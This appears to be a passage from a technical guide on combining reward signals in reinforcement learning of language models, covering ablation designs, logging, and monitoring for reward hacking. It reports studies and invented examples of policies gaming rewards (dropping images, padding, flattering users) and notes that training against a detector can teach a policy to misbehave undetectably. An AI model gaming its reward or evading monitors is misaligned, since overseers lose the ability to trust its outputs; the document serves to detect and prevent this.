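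Signals in different stages never share a denominator, but they still train the same parameters. A later stage starts from the behaviour that the earlier one taught, and can undo it. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) looks for such conflict during the second stage by computing the gradients of the current and previous objectives and measuring the cosine of the angle between them. A negative cosine means that the two objectives pull the parameters in opposing directions. The paper uses this method with direct preference optimisation, which learns from stored pairs. To apply it to reinforcement learning, a team would have to score fresh rollouts with the earlier stage's reward.

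| Method | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Signals with similar spread | The signal with the largest spread dominates |
| Separate normalisation | Signals of similar importance on different scales | Rare failures get large advantages, and the main signal may be diluted |
| Gating | One signal that clearly matters most | Errors in the gating signal affect the others |
| Constraint or veto | Limits that nothing should outweigh | A false alarm cancels a good rollout, or a rising multiplier weakens other signals |
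| Separate stages | Domains with different prompts and graders | Later training undoes earlier training |

Developers can combine these, as Liu and colleagues did with gating and separate normalisation.

### Checks to run on logged scores

A team can run four checks on each batch, or on a sample of batches:

1. Compute the standard deviation of each weighted signal within groups, the covariance of each pair, and every signal's share of the total variance.
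2. Count the groups in which every advantage is zero, and the groups in which only one signal varies.
3. Count the rollouts on which two signals have advantages of opposite sign.
4. Leave out each signal in turn, recompute the advantages, and count how many change sign.

The first check shows whether the weights have the intended effect. If a safety signal has a large weight but contributes 1% of the variance, its scores may hardly vary. This is harmless if nearly every rollout is safe, but worrying if the grader gives safe and unsafe rollouts similar scores.

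Groups with zero advantage should be sorted by cause. If every reward signal is equal across a group's rollouts, the prompt is probably too easy or too hard. If the signals differ but their totals are equal, combining them has hidden information that another combination rule might recover. Some methods drop zero-advantage groups from the loss or add an imaginary rollout with the maximum reward, but neither addresses signals that cancel each other out.

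Two unrelated reward signals would disagree in sign about half the time by chance, so measured conflict rates need to be compared with that baseline. *From Competition to Synergy* (2025) examined 300 groups of 12 generated images and found conflicting rewards for about 50.2% of the images in a typical group. The paper treats this as a sign of fundamental conflict, although it is close to the chance rate. For normally distributed signals with correlation ρ, the expected rate is arccos(ρ)/π, which is 30% at a correlation of +0.6 and 70% at −0.6. The baseline also matters for methods such as *GD²PO* (2026), which filters out rollouts whose rewards disagree, because a filter based only on sign would discard about half of the data if the two signals were unrelated.

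The fourth check is the closest to an ablation. If removing the clarity reward reverses the sign of 2% of advantages, the reward mostly changes the size of updates. At 30%, it often determines which responses the policy learns to repeat.

All four checks show how the rewards interact arithmetically on the current policy's rollouts, but they do not predict what the policy will learn. Two signals can have equal influence and no covariance at the start of a run, and training may still improve one at the expense of the other because the first is easier to satisfy. This happened with length and correctness in the maths experiment. The scores show which responses received more reward, but not how easily the policy can learn to produce more of them.

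## Removing one reward at a time to find interactions

To find out what the policy learns from a reward, a team has to run a leave-one-reward-out ablation, which means retraining without that reward and comparing the new policy with the original.

Removing one reward at a time is based on an ML Test Score test in which teams show that every feature is beneficial, since each one adds maintenance work. Breck and colleagues suggest computing correlation coefficients, training models on only one or two features, or training a set of models that each lack one feature.

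All three methods can use a fixed label when applied to features. A team can correlate each feature with the label and compare models by their error on the same test set. A reward has no such label, and the total reward is a poor substitute because its range depends on which signals are in the stack. In the train example, the highest possible total is 1.7 with all three signals and 1.2 without clarity. The run without clarity would probably earn a lower total even if its responses were better.

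### Choosing what to measure

The team therefore needs measurements from outside the reward. For example, one of the rewards for Verma's search agent was for grounding, which a program computed by comparing the answer with the retrieved text. By step 1,000 of one run, grounding had reached about 88%, but the share of held-out questions answered correctly had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. A comparison based on grounding would have favoured a policy that was getting worse.

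Accuracy alone isn't enough to show the effect of removing a reward. Verma describes two agents with the same accuracy, one that searches for its answers and one that guesses from memory. Removing a reward for searching could turn the first kind of agent into the second without changing its accuracy.

Reasonable measurements include accuracy according to a trusted check, the rate of each known bad behaviour, response length and the number of tool calls. If the removed reward is a clarity judge, people or a different judge should rate clarity. The team should choose the measurements and their scales before training, and test every policy on the same prompts.

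### What removing a signal means

Deleting a signal also changes the influence of the others, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total. Suppose the weighted scores of signals A and B are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 within a group. A's coefficient in the advantage then depends on how the team removes B:

| What the team does with B | A's coefficient |
|---|---|
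| Keeps it | 0.71 |
| Deletes it | 1.00 |
| Deletes it and halves A's weight | 1.00 |
| Deletes it but still divides by the full stack's standard deviation | 0.71 |
| Shuffles its scores among the rollouts in each group | about 0.71 |

Halving A's weight has no effect because the normalisation cancels the change. To keep A's influence constant, the team has to rescale the advantages instead, for example by computing B's scores and using them only in the normalisation's denominator.

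Shuffling B's scores keeps their distribution but breaks their connection to the responses. Half the variance in the advantages is then noise, so training is less stable and the team needs more runs. Shuffling also removes any correlation between A and B, so if that correlation was +0.6, A's coefficient rises from 0.56 to about 0.71.

Deletion is the right choice for learning what would happen if the team dropped the signal from the next release, while rescaling or shuffling comes closer to showing what the signal's information contributes.

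When one reward gates another, the team also needs to decide whether to remove the gate. For example, if clarity counts only when the answer is correct, the team can remove the points for correctness and keep the gate, or remove both. These are different experiments, so the record of the run should state which one the team performed.

Settings outside the reward have to stay the same, since they can have larger effects than a reward. When Verma let the search agent take four turns per question, its accuracy on questions that require several searches rose by about 15 percentage points. If the turn limit had changed along with a reward, the gain might have looked like an effect of the reward.

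### When to compare, and how many runs to make

The simplest way to compare policies trained with and without a reward signal is after an equal number of training steps. But removing a signal can make the policy change faster or slower, so after 500 steps one policy may have moved much further from the starting model than the other. If quality falls with distance, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained without the signal could look worse only because it had moved further, even if both policies have the same quality at any given distance.

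Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence avoids this problem but hides any real difference in training speed. It is better to save checkpoints throughout both runs and plot each behaviour against both steps and KL divergence. If the ablated policy is worse on both plots, neither training speed nor KL divergence explains the result.

Two runs of the same stack can also differ by chance, so each stack needs several random seeds. This matters more for interactions than for single removals. The interaction formula combines four averages, one for each combination of two signals. If each has an independent standard error of s, the variance of the result is

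s² + s² + s² + s² = 4s²

The interaction therefore has a standard error of 2s, where s is the standard error of a single cell. The effect of a single removal, which compares two cells, has a standard error of about 1.4s.

Suppose the rate of a bad behaviour varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With three seeds per cell, the standard error is 1.7 points for each cell and 3.5 points for the interaction, which is calculated from four cells. An interaction of 18 points would be obvious, but one of five points could be noise. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 2.5 points would require six seeds per cell, or 24 training runs for one pair of signals.

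### Two safeguards and two harmful additions

The invented example below gives the rate of a bad behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false claim, for two pairs of signals. The rest of the stack stays the same.

| | Two safeguards | Two harmful additions |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 5% | 25% |
| Either signal alone | 5% | 6% |
| Neither signal | 40% | 5% |
| Effect of removing one from the full stack | 0 points | −19 points |
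| Effect of adding one to the stack without either | −35 points | +1 point |
| Interaction | 35 points | 18 points |

The safeguards might be an honesty judge and a reward model that both penalise false statements. Either one alone keeps the rate of false statements at 5%, so a leave-one-out ablation shows no effect for either. If a team concluded that both were useless and dropped them, the rate would jump to 40%.

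The team could also make this mistake over two releases. It might drop the honesty judge in the first, see no harm, and drop the reward model in the second based on the old ablation. A new ablation after the first change would have shown that the reward model was now worth 35 points. Teams should therefore remove one signal at a time and repeat the ablations after each removal.

The harmful additions cause the opposite problem. Testing each signal separately, as OpenAI often did with changes to GPT-4o, shows an increase of only one point. Removing either signal from the full stack reveals the harm, because the rate falls by 19 points. These drops don't measure each signal's share of the increase, since they add up to 38 points and the two signals together raised the rate by only 20.

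For two signals, the interaction is a signal's effect in the full stack minus its effect without the other signal. For a harmful addition, this is 19 − 1 = 18. A team can therefore detect interactions by training both with each signal alone and with each signal removed, two of the methods that Breck and colleagues suggest. With more than two signals, the difference combines a signal's interactions with all the others, and positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

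Training a policy with only the safeguard reward can also be misleading. If the bad behaviour appears only when another reward encourages it, the safeguard has nothing to restrain. A better test for hidden safeguards is to remove a group of them at once. If this does far more harm than expected from the single removals, the team can put half of the group back and repeat the test to find which ones matter.

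### What the designs cost

The number of runs grows quickly with the number of signals. For a realistic price per run, the best source is Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They developed a training recipe called ScaleRL and spent up to 16,000 GPU-hours on each ablation of an 8-billion-parameter model. At that price, with one seed per stack, the designs for eight signals cost:

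| Design | Runs | GPU-hours | Interactions it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stack and single removals | 9 | 144,000 | None |
| The same, plus each signal alone | 17 | 272,000 | Each signal with all the others combined |
| Full stack, single removals and all pairs removed | 37 | 592,000 | Each pair, with the other six signals present |
| Fractional factorial | 64 | 1,024,000 | Each pair, averaged over different stacks |
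| All combinations | 256 | 4.1 million | All, including those among three or more signals |

The whole study by Khatri and colleagues took a little over 400,000 GPU-hours. Even the 37-run design would take more than that, before any repeats with other seeds.

A fractional factorial design trains models on a chosen subset of the possible signal combinations. For signals A to H, a team can use all 64 combinations of A to F, adding G whenever an even number of A, B, C and D are present, and H whenever an even number of A, B, E and F are. These 64 runs separate all 28 pairwise interactions from each other and from the effects of single signals, provided that larger interactions are negligible. In this design, a three-way interaction of C, D and G would be indistinguishable from an interaction between A and B.

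The fractional factorial measures each pair much more precisely than the 37-run design because every run contributes to every estimate. For any pair, 16 of the 64 runs include both signals, 16 include neither, 16 include only the first, and 16 include only the second. If single runs have a standard deviation of three points, the interaction estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with six in the 37-run design. The 37-run design would need 16 seeds per configuration, or 592 runs, to match that precision.

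But many of the 64 stacks are ones nobody would release. Half of them lack the correctness reward, and a policy trained without it may behave so differently that the averages are a poor guide to the real stack. The team can instead keep the essential signals in every run and vary the rest. With five signals to vary, the team can separate the ten pairwise interactions in only 16 runs, but it then needs repeated runs to estimate the noise.

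Some teams may prefer one number per signal, such as the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages a signal's effect over every order in which a team could add the signals. Each of the two harmful signals adds one point if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 10. These values divide the 20-point increase fairly, but they would be the same if each signal added 10 points independently, so the Shapley value is a poor way to find interactions. Computing it exactly also requires measuring every combination of signals.

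If the team already suspects a particular pair of rewards, it needs to train with only four stacks: one with both rewards, two with only one of them, and one with neither. For the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the team would keep the correctness reward in all four and vary the length and format rewards. Comparing the results would show whether length alone caused the short wrong answers or whether format contributed. At ScaleRL's compute per run, one seed of each stack would take 64,000 GPU-hours. To choose which pairs to test, the team can look for shared ancestors in the dependency graph and strong correlations in the logged scores.

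### What ScaleRL found

Khatri and colleagues mostly ablated parts of the training algorithm, not rewards, but their study shows why it is useful to both add and remove components. They first tested design choices by adding them to a baseline, usually in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best ones into ScaleRL and switched them back to their baseline versions one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each.

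To compare the runs, they fitted a curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out maths problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training, and C is the compute used so far. A is the asymptote, the pass rate at which the curve would eventually level off. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Three runs of the full recipe gave an error margin of ±0.02 for A.

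One component, a precision fix, computes the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Adding it to the baseline raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the full recipe made little difference.

The effect therefore shrank from 0.09 to about zero when the other components were present, an interaction of roughly −0.09. If the error margin of ±0.02 applies to all four cells and their errors are independent, the margin for the interaction is ±0.04, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The comparison is less exact because the runs on the baseline were shorter.

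The full recipe uses a different loss function, which probably makes it less sensitive to the mismatch. Khatri and colleagues report that the fix gives large gains with losses like GRPO's because it reduces numerical instability. They kept it in the recipe and tested it again on a larger mixture-of-experts model, where removing it did hurt performance. A team that had deleted the fix after the first test would have gotten worse results on the larger model.

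Some removals affected speed more than the final result. For example, going back to the baseline's loss function left the asymptote about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. The study's closest equivalent to a reward ablation compares cutting off long responses with penalising them. The researchers list length penalties among the choices that mainly affect efficiency.

### Ablations of rewards

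Several studies remove rewards directly, but none of those below trains all the combinations needed to measure an interaction between two individual rewards. The most informative, *LLM-I* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), trained models to write illustrated articles using image search, an image generator, code and an image editor. A rule-based reward checks the number of images. A text judge rates the writing and the use of tools, and an image judge rates the pictures and how well they fit the text. The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on a public benchmark.

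| Rewards used in training | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 6.24 |
| All three | 8.18 |
| Both judges, no rule | 4.76 |
| Rule and image judge | 7.85 |
| Rule and text judge | 7.76 |

The rule has the smallest weight of the three, at 0.2, but removing it does by far the most damage. Without it, the policy learns to score highly by leaving out the images.

Removing the text judge lowers the score by 0.33 points, and removing the image judge lowers it by 0.42. Guo and colleagues suggest that these losses are small because the judges' abilities probably overlap, which would make the judges redundant, like the two safeguards. But each judge might instead contribute little. Training with the rule alone would distinguish these explanations. The policy should score about 7.43 if the two effects add up, and lower if each judge compensates for the other's removal.

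Even without that run, the published scores suggest an interaction between the rule and the pair of judges. The formula gives 8.18 − 4.76 + 6.24 minus the score with the rule alone, or 9.66 minus that score. The interaction is therefore positive unless the rule alone would score at least 9.66. The highest score the paper reports for any system on this benchmark is 8.66, and the rule doesn't measure quality, so a positive interaction is very likely. Its source is less clear because the rule also gates the image judge's score, so removing the rule may have changed two signals at once.

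Removing a reward can also have no effect because the policy had nothing left to learn from it. In *STVG-R1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify an object in a video and the period in which an event occurs. They rewarded overlap with the correct period, choosing the right object, and following a format that puts the reasoning and the answer in tags. Removing the format reward left the training curves nearly identical, which they attribute to the starting model already being able to use the tags.

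Another possible explanation is that the other two rewards also enforce the format, which they would if the program that scores the answers can read them only in the right format. To check this, a team could measure how often the starting model uses the tags. If it nearly always does, the format reward was unnecessary for this model, but a different starting model might still need it.

Researchers can also vary a reward's weight instead of removing it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained small models on synthetic logic problems, with one reward for the correct answer and one for correct reasoning. They tried six weights for the reasoning reward, from 0 to 1, and gave the remaining weight to the answer reward. A response with a wrong answer earned nothing, whatever the weights.

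Because of this gate, the sweep changed only the reward for a correct answer with faulty reasoning, which fell from 1 when reasoning had no weight to 0 when it had all the weight. A response with a correct answer and correct reasoning earned 1 at every setting.

With no weight on reasoning, training made the model worse at abductive problems, where it has to work out a missing event or fact. A weight of 0.2 was enough to reverse this. GRPO's normalisation may explain why so little was needed. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct and half have correct reasoning. Every advantage is zero if reasoning has no weight, but any positive weight gives advantages of +1 to the answers with correct reasoning and −1 to the rest.

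The result is harder to interpret because the evaluation counted a response as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. Training without the reasoning reward may have damaged the written reasoning without reducing the number of correct final answers. The sweep also used a model with only 107 million parameters and two mixtures of training data. Zhu and colleagues ran each training recipe once, and warn that their confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs.

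Verma changed how the rewards were combined. In the run where accuracy fell, the total reward was the sum of five signals, so the policy could earn reward for good search behaviour without a correct answer. Training collapsed around step 1,302, as responses grew until the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit and training collapsed again at step 1,416, which is good evidence that the old limit was not the cause. This doesn't show which of the five signals the policy exploited. Finding that out would require removing each signal separately.

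Verma also reports that training collapsed when answer accuracy was the only reward but not when there were several, and that the agent made too many tool calls without the behavioural rewards. These results suggest that the behavioural rewards matter as a group. But when they weren't gated on correctness, the policy raised its total reward while its answers got worse, so their value seems to depend on the gate.

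### Do small runs predict large ones?

Small models make the complete designs practical. At the 64 GPU-hours that Plesner and colleagues needed per run, testing all 256 combinations of eight signals would take about 16,400 GPU-hours. One ablation of ScaleRL took roughly as much compute, although the two studies used different chips. It is unclear whether the results would hold for a larger model or a longer run.

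For longer runs, Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the next 8,000. They also extrapolated their largest run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A team could use the same method to stop its ablations halfway, which would nearly halve the compute they use.

Comparing raw scores early in training is much riskier. Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.30 and B is 2. The full stack has an asymptote of 0.61 and reaches half of its gain after 2,500 GPU-hours. Without one reward, the asymptote is 0.55, but the model reaches half of its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours.

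| GPU-hours | Full stack | One reward removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Removing the reward seems to improve results by eight points after 2,000 hours, but lowers them by five after 16,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues saw this kind of reversal with batch size, where small batches looked better early on but fell behind later.

Smooth pass-rate curves are also little help in detecting sudden changes in other behaviours. Verma classed the search agent's state at step 500 as a real success, but its accuracy had dropped by step 1,000. An ablation that ended at step 500 would have missed the problem.

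Results are less likely to transfer between model sizes, as the precision fix showed. As with small trials of a single grader, finding a harmful interaction is more informative than finding none. Repeating the small experiment at two or three model sizes would at least show whether the interaction grows with size.

### Why each ablated policy produces different data

Removing a reward changes the responses that all the other graders score, whereas in a feature ablation every model trains on the same examples with one column missing.

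Suppose a team removes a length penalty, and the share of responses that users approve of falls by 12 percentage points. Length itself might account for four of those points. The other eight might occur because the reward model has seen few long responses and mistakenly rewards padding in them. If the team later retrains the reward model on long responses, the same ablation might show a loss of only four points. The result therefore applies to one version of the stack, and the team should repeat the ablation whenever any other grader changes significantly.

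The team can learn more from each run by still computing the removed signal's scores but leaving them out of the advantages. If the format score stays at 99% after the team removes the format reward, either the policy has kept a behavior it already had or another reward maintains it. If the score drops but no other measurement changes, the reward trained a behavior that may not matter.

It also helps to have people label rollouts from both policies, and to use those labels to measure each remaining grader's error rate on each policy's rollouts. In the length example, the reward model would make errors much more often on the ablated policy's responses, which would suggest that it is part of the cause.

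A more direct test trains two copies of the same checkpoint on the same stored rollouts, taken from a short stretch of the full run. One copy is trained with all the signals and the other without the length penalty, so any difference between them comes from the changed advantages. The ordinary ablation also includes the effect of new responses, and comparing the two results gives a rough idea of how much that effect adds. The stretch has to be short because, with each update, the stored rollouts become less representative of what the copies would generate.

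## Monitoring rewards during training and after release

Monitoring uses the training run already in progress, so it takes far less compute than an ablation, which requires a second run. It can also detect effects that nobody planned to test, while an ablation tests only the signals a team already has questions about.

### Logging each signal separately

For every rollout, the training code should store each grader's raw score, the score after any gate, the weighted score and the final advantage. Different events can lead to the same weighted score. In the example below, clarity has a weight of 0.5 and counts only if the answer is correct:

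| Event | Raw clarity | After the gate | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, unclear explanation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, clear explanation | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer, judge crashes | None | 0 | 0 |

If the average weighted clarity drops, the policy may be writing worse explanations or worse answers, or the judge may be failing. A log of weighted scores isn't enough to identify the cause.

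Verma recommends keeping one record per rollout, with the response, the tool calls, a digest of what the tools returned, the total reward, each reward component, and flags for truncation and parsing errors. Each record should also include the versions of the reward and parsing code, so that a team can rescore old rollouts after changing either. He suggests keeping all evaluation records but only a sample of training records if the volume is too high. The volume is often low enough to keep everything, since a run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts of 2,000 tokens each produces about 8 gigabytes of text.

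His own training software gave the reward function only the response text and the reference answer, so he had to extract the tool calls from the text. With this kind of setup, a parsing error can make an agent that searched look like one that didn't, so the error flag is worth storing.

### Signals with zero weight

A team can also run a grader on every rollout and give its score zero weight in the reward. Training then doesn't directly push the policy to raise that score, so it is a useful comparison for the scores that contribute to the reward.

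For example, a team might reward clear explanations using one judge's scores and log the scores of a second judge, built on a different model, at zero weight. Both judges' scores average 0.60 at the start. By step 600 the first judge's average is 0.85 and the second's is 0.62, so the policy has mostly learned something that raises only the first judge's scores. If both averages had risen to 0.85, the explanations might really be clearer, or the two judges might share a bias.

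Giving a new reward zero weight is also an easy way to test it. The team can recompute the logged advantages as if the new signal had its intended weight and count how many change sign. But these scores are for a policy that hasn't been trained on the new reward, so they don't show how reliable the grader will be once the policy is trained on it.

The code has to keep a zero-weight signal out of gates, data filters and checkpoint selection, because using it in any of these would let it influence the resulting model. If the grader is expensive, scoring a random 5% of rollouts is enough to track the signal's average.

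### Entropy, length and distance from the starting policy

Three further measurements describe the policy. Entropy measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, and a low value means it nearly always writes the same thing. Response length shows how its output is changing, and KL divergence measures how far it has moved from the starting policy.

*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on science questions in which low entropy was a sign of a problem that the held-out validation score did not show. Entropy fell to about 0.2, against a healthy range of 0.7 to 0.8. The validation score still rose slightly, while the score on a separate test set dropped. Validation scores had guided the choice of training settings, so they were no longer a fully independent check.

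In their automated tuner, a language model examines a GRPO run, changes settings such as the learning rate and the KL penalty, and resumes training from a saved checkpoint. To find out how much the diagnostics help, the researchers hid them from the tuner in one experiment, which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on music theory questions.

| Condition | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.5% |
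| Default settings, no tuner | 44.0% |
| Tuner that sees only the reward | 49.5% |
| Tuner that also sees KL divergence, entropy, gradient norms, clipping and length | 61.5% |
| The same diagnostics with a weaker language model as tuner | 39.5% |

The diagnostics added 12 points, or about 2.4 standard errors with 200 test questions. But the paper gives only one figure per condition, so a lucky search could account for part of the gap. The last row suggests that diagnostics help only a reader who can interpret them.

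The experiment shows that the total reward leaves out information that is useful for choosing training settings. It doesn't test whether logging rewards separately helps, because the researchers didn't hide separate rewards. It also doesn't test whether monitoring catches reward hacking, because the reward functions were fixed and the tuner optimized for a higher score.

### Held-out behaviours and reading

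The team should also test saved checkpoints on a probe set of prompts that measure behaviour the reward doesn't score, such as how often the policy endorses a false claim. The probe set needs enough prompts to give a reliable result. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a trivia benchmark with about 36 questions and 55.6% with 500. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 with 500.

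People should also read full rollouts. A random sample of 50 will usually include a habit that appears in 5% of rollouts, but a reader may miss it if it appears only once. So it helps to add some of the highest-scoring rollouts, where a rewarded habit should be more common, and some on which two graders disagree strongly.

### Three patterns in the logs

#### Total reward rises while a held-out measure falls

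Verma's preface describes a search agent whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. Accuracy had dropped by step 1,000, when the training score was about 0.50, and training collapsed at step 1,302. Measuring held-out accuracy could therefore have given at least 300 steps' warning.

Either reward hacking or overfitting to the training prompts could explain this pattern. The team can tell them apart by running the training graders on the held-out responses. If the graders' scores have risen there too, the graders and the trusted measure give conflicting results on the same responses, which suggests reward hacking. If the reward has risen only on the training prompts, the policy has probably overfit to them. The team should also check that the evaluation can still parse the answers.

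A flat reward is harder to interpret. In Verma's runs, reward and evaluation curves trailed changes in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so he advises against stopping a run after a short plateau. He also checks the share of groups in which every rollout has the same score. If that share is low, the model may be learning even though the curves don't show it yet. If it is high and held-out accuracy is also flat, the policy can't learn from most of the prompts.

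#### One signal rises as another falls

Suppose average correctness falls from 0.60 to 0.55 while clarity rises from 0.50 to 0.80. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the total reward rises from 0.85 to 0.95, so a chart of the total would not show the drop in correctness.

Because averages can't show whether the policy traded correctness for clarity, the team can sort prompts by how much their clarity scores rose. If correctness fell most on the prompts where clarity rose most, a trade-off is likely. If it fell on other prompts, the policy may be losing a skill, or the verifier may have changed. Some trade-offs are intentional, such as when a length penalty slightly reduces accuracy, so the team should decide in advance how large a loss it will accept.

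#### Every signal rises while an unrewarded behaviour changes

In this case the reward log looks normal, and only measurements other than the reward can reveal the problem. The goblins spread this way, and so did the notes to a reviewer in Claude Mythos Preview.

Learning an exploit may change a policy's behaviour in ways that have little resemblance to the exploit, as Anthropic found when it deliberately trained a model on exploitable environments. A team that finds an exploit in one environment should therefore test for serious misbehaviour elsewhere, even if the exploit looks trivial.

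### How well automated detectors work

Nobody can read every rollout, so developers use language models to detect reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines material from eleven public datasets into a benchmark for this task. On its main set of open-ended responses, off-the-shelf models scored between 0.817 and 0.962 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random example of hacking above a random honest one. The four strongest models did worse on two datasets of long tasks that involve tool use.

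Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of hacked rollouts and 5% of honest ones. If one rollout in 1,000 involves hacking, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The alarm rate can still show that hacking has increased. If hacking grows to 2% of rollouts, the share flagged rises from 5.1% to 6.7%, a clear change in samples of 5,000. This works only if the detector's error rate on honest rollouts stays the same, so people should label some flagged rollouts at each stage.

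*hacktrace* (2026), a study of code generation, finds that detectors trained on outcomes could separate successful shortcuts from honest passes but not failed shortcut attempts from honest failures. This seriously limits their use for early warning, because a policy may try an exploit many times before it works.

#### Dating the start of reward hacking

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether detectors could identify when hacking began. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against an LLM judge and added a 0.5 bonus for a known shortcut, such as praising one's own answer. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. They logged the judge's score and the bonus separately, so they could date the start of hacking to the point where the bonus and the shortcut had both become common.

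The detectors received only the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores. A simple monitor, which looked at three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Giving the monitor the total score did not help. Agents that could choose which steps to inspect and write their own analysis code found the hacking in all six. The best agent's estimate of when the hacking started was off by 20 steps on average, and it cost about five cents per run. Another agent placed the start 302 steps too early because it mistook longer answers for the hack.

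These results probably overstate how well the agents would work as live alarms. The agents examined complete logs after training, so they could compare early responses with later ones in which the shortcut was obvious. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agents would raise false alarms on clean runs. The agents also sometimes named the wrong cause. One identified when self-praise began in a set of medical answers to within a step, but described the self-praise as a formatting template.

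The study also suggests which faults to expect first. Shortcuts that were about as common in good answers as in bad ones during the first 60 steps took hold between steps 68 and 116. The two that were clearly less common in good answers took until about step 460 or later. This may be because the legitimate part of the reward reinforces whatever accompanies good work, and so can help a policy discover a flaw in another signal. Six runs are too few to establish this, but a team can make the same comparison from its own early logs.

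*SimHack* (2026), which logged 325 training runs on coding problems, finds that the start of hacking depends on the training settings, chance, and how often the initial model hacks. Sampling more rollouts per prompt made hacking start earlier. Because chance plays a part, one run without hacking does not show that a reward stack is safe from it. Once hacking began, the shortcut became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps in every run but one, so checks every few hundred steps could come too late.

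### From an alarm to a cause

After an alarm, the team has to work out which signal, if any, is responsible. OpenAI's goblin investigation suggests a sequence that other teams can follow:

1. Locate the slice of prompts or conditions where the behaviour is most common.
2. Within that slice, pair responses to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without.
3. Compare the scores that each reward signal gave to the two responses.
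4. Check whether the behaviour is also growing where the suspected reward does not apply.
5. Change or remove that signal, retrain, and measure the behaviour again.

#### A worked audit

Suppose a policy now opens 11% of its answers by praising the user's question, up from 2%. On advice prompts, which make up a fifth of the data, the rate has risen from 4% to 47%. On all other prompts, it has risen only from 1.5% to 2%. Advice prompts are therefore the slice to investigate.

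The team picks 200 advice prompts and, for each, takes two stored rollouts from the same checkpoint, one with praise and one without. It should use a checkpoint from the period when the habit was spreading, because if 99% of rollouts contained praise, only about 8% of groups of eight would include a response without it, and those prompts might be unusual.

| Signal | Weight | Average score difference (praise minus no praise) | Standard error | Weighted difference |
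|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | +0.02 | 0.02 | +0.020 |
| Clarity | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 |
| User approval | 0.5 | +0.16 | 0.02 | +0.080 |
| Honesty | 1 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.030 |
| Total | | | | +0.065 |

The user approval signal scores responses with praise clearly higher, and the honesty signal scores them slightly lower. Without user approval, the total difference would be −0.015, which is too close to zero to predict whether the habit would become less common.

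As with drift alarms, the more signals a team tests, the more likely it is that one will, by chance, appear to favour the behaviour. The team can guard against this by repeating the comparison on new prompts.

The paired responses may differ in more than the praise, so the team deletes the praise from the 200 responses and scores them again. If user approval drops by 0.12, the praise itself accounts for three quarters of the 0.16 difference. The other 0.04 comes from things that tend to accompany praise, such as a warmer tone. OpenAI did not report this kind of edit in its goblin audit.

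Next, the team checks prompts that never receive the approval reward. If praise has also grown on maths problems, from 0.2% to 0.9%, the habit has probably transferred, and removing praise from the advice data alone won't be enough.

#### Testing the fix

The audit shows what the graders prefer, but finding out how the model behaves without that preference requires retraining. The team could remove the approval reward, lower its weight, or retrain the approval model on pairs that differ only in the praise. Adding a separate penalty for praise is riskier because it creates a correction cascade. Training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared and exclude any fine-tuning data made from the affected rollouts.

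*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) judges fixes by the share of random seeds in which the policy still ends up hacking and by the policy's performance once the loophole is closed. Both measures are necessary because a single run without hacking may be luck, and a fix that stops the hacking may also stop the policy from learning the task.

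### When a monitor becomes a reward

Once a detector's verdict is added to the reward, a fall in alarms no longer shows whether the policy is behaving better, even if the detector worked well before. Training can reduce alarms by teaching the policy to stop misbehaving or to misbehave in ways the detector doesn't recognise.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that monitoring metrics also come under optimisation pressure when developers use them to decide when to stop training. This pressure is weaker, because the developer uses the metric only to choose among checkpoints, not to compute each update. But a developer who discards every run that triggers an alarm will eventually keep one that passes, which may be sound or may have a problem the detector missed.

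Training against a monitor can still be worthwhile. A policy can also satisfy a monitor by writing useless responses, so *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* counts a run as a failure if correctness drops below half the original model's rate. A team that trains against a monitor needs another measure that doesn't influence training or checkpoint selection, preferably one with a different base model and different training data.

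### Canaries, A/B tests and rollback

Before release, a model has run only on prompts that its developers chose. A canary release gives it to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and expands in stages if nothing goes wrong. At each stage the team monitors behaviour rates, complaints and errors, and the expansion halts automatically if any of these passes a set limit. A fault that affects one in 10,000 responses should appear about 100 times in a million. Slower effects, such as growing emotional reliance on a chatbot, won't show up in a canary release that lasts a day.

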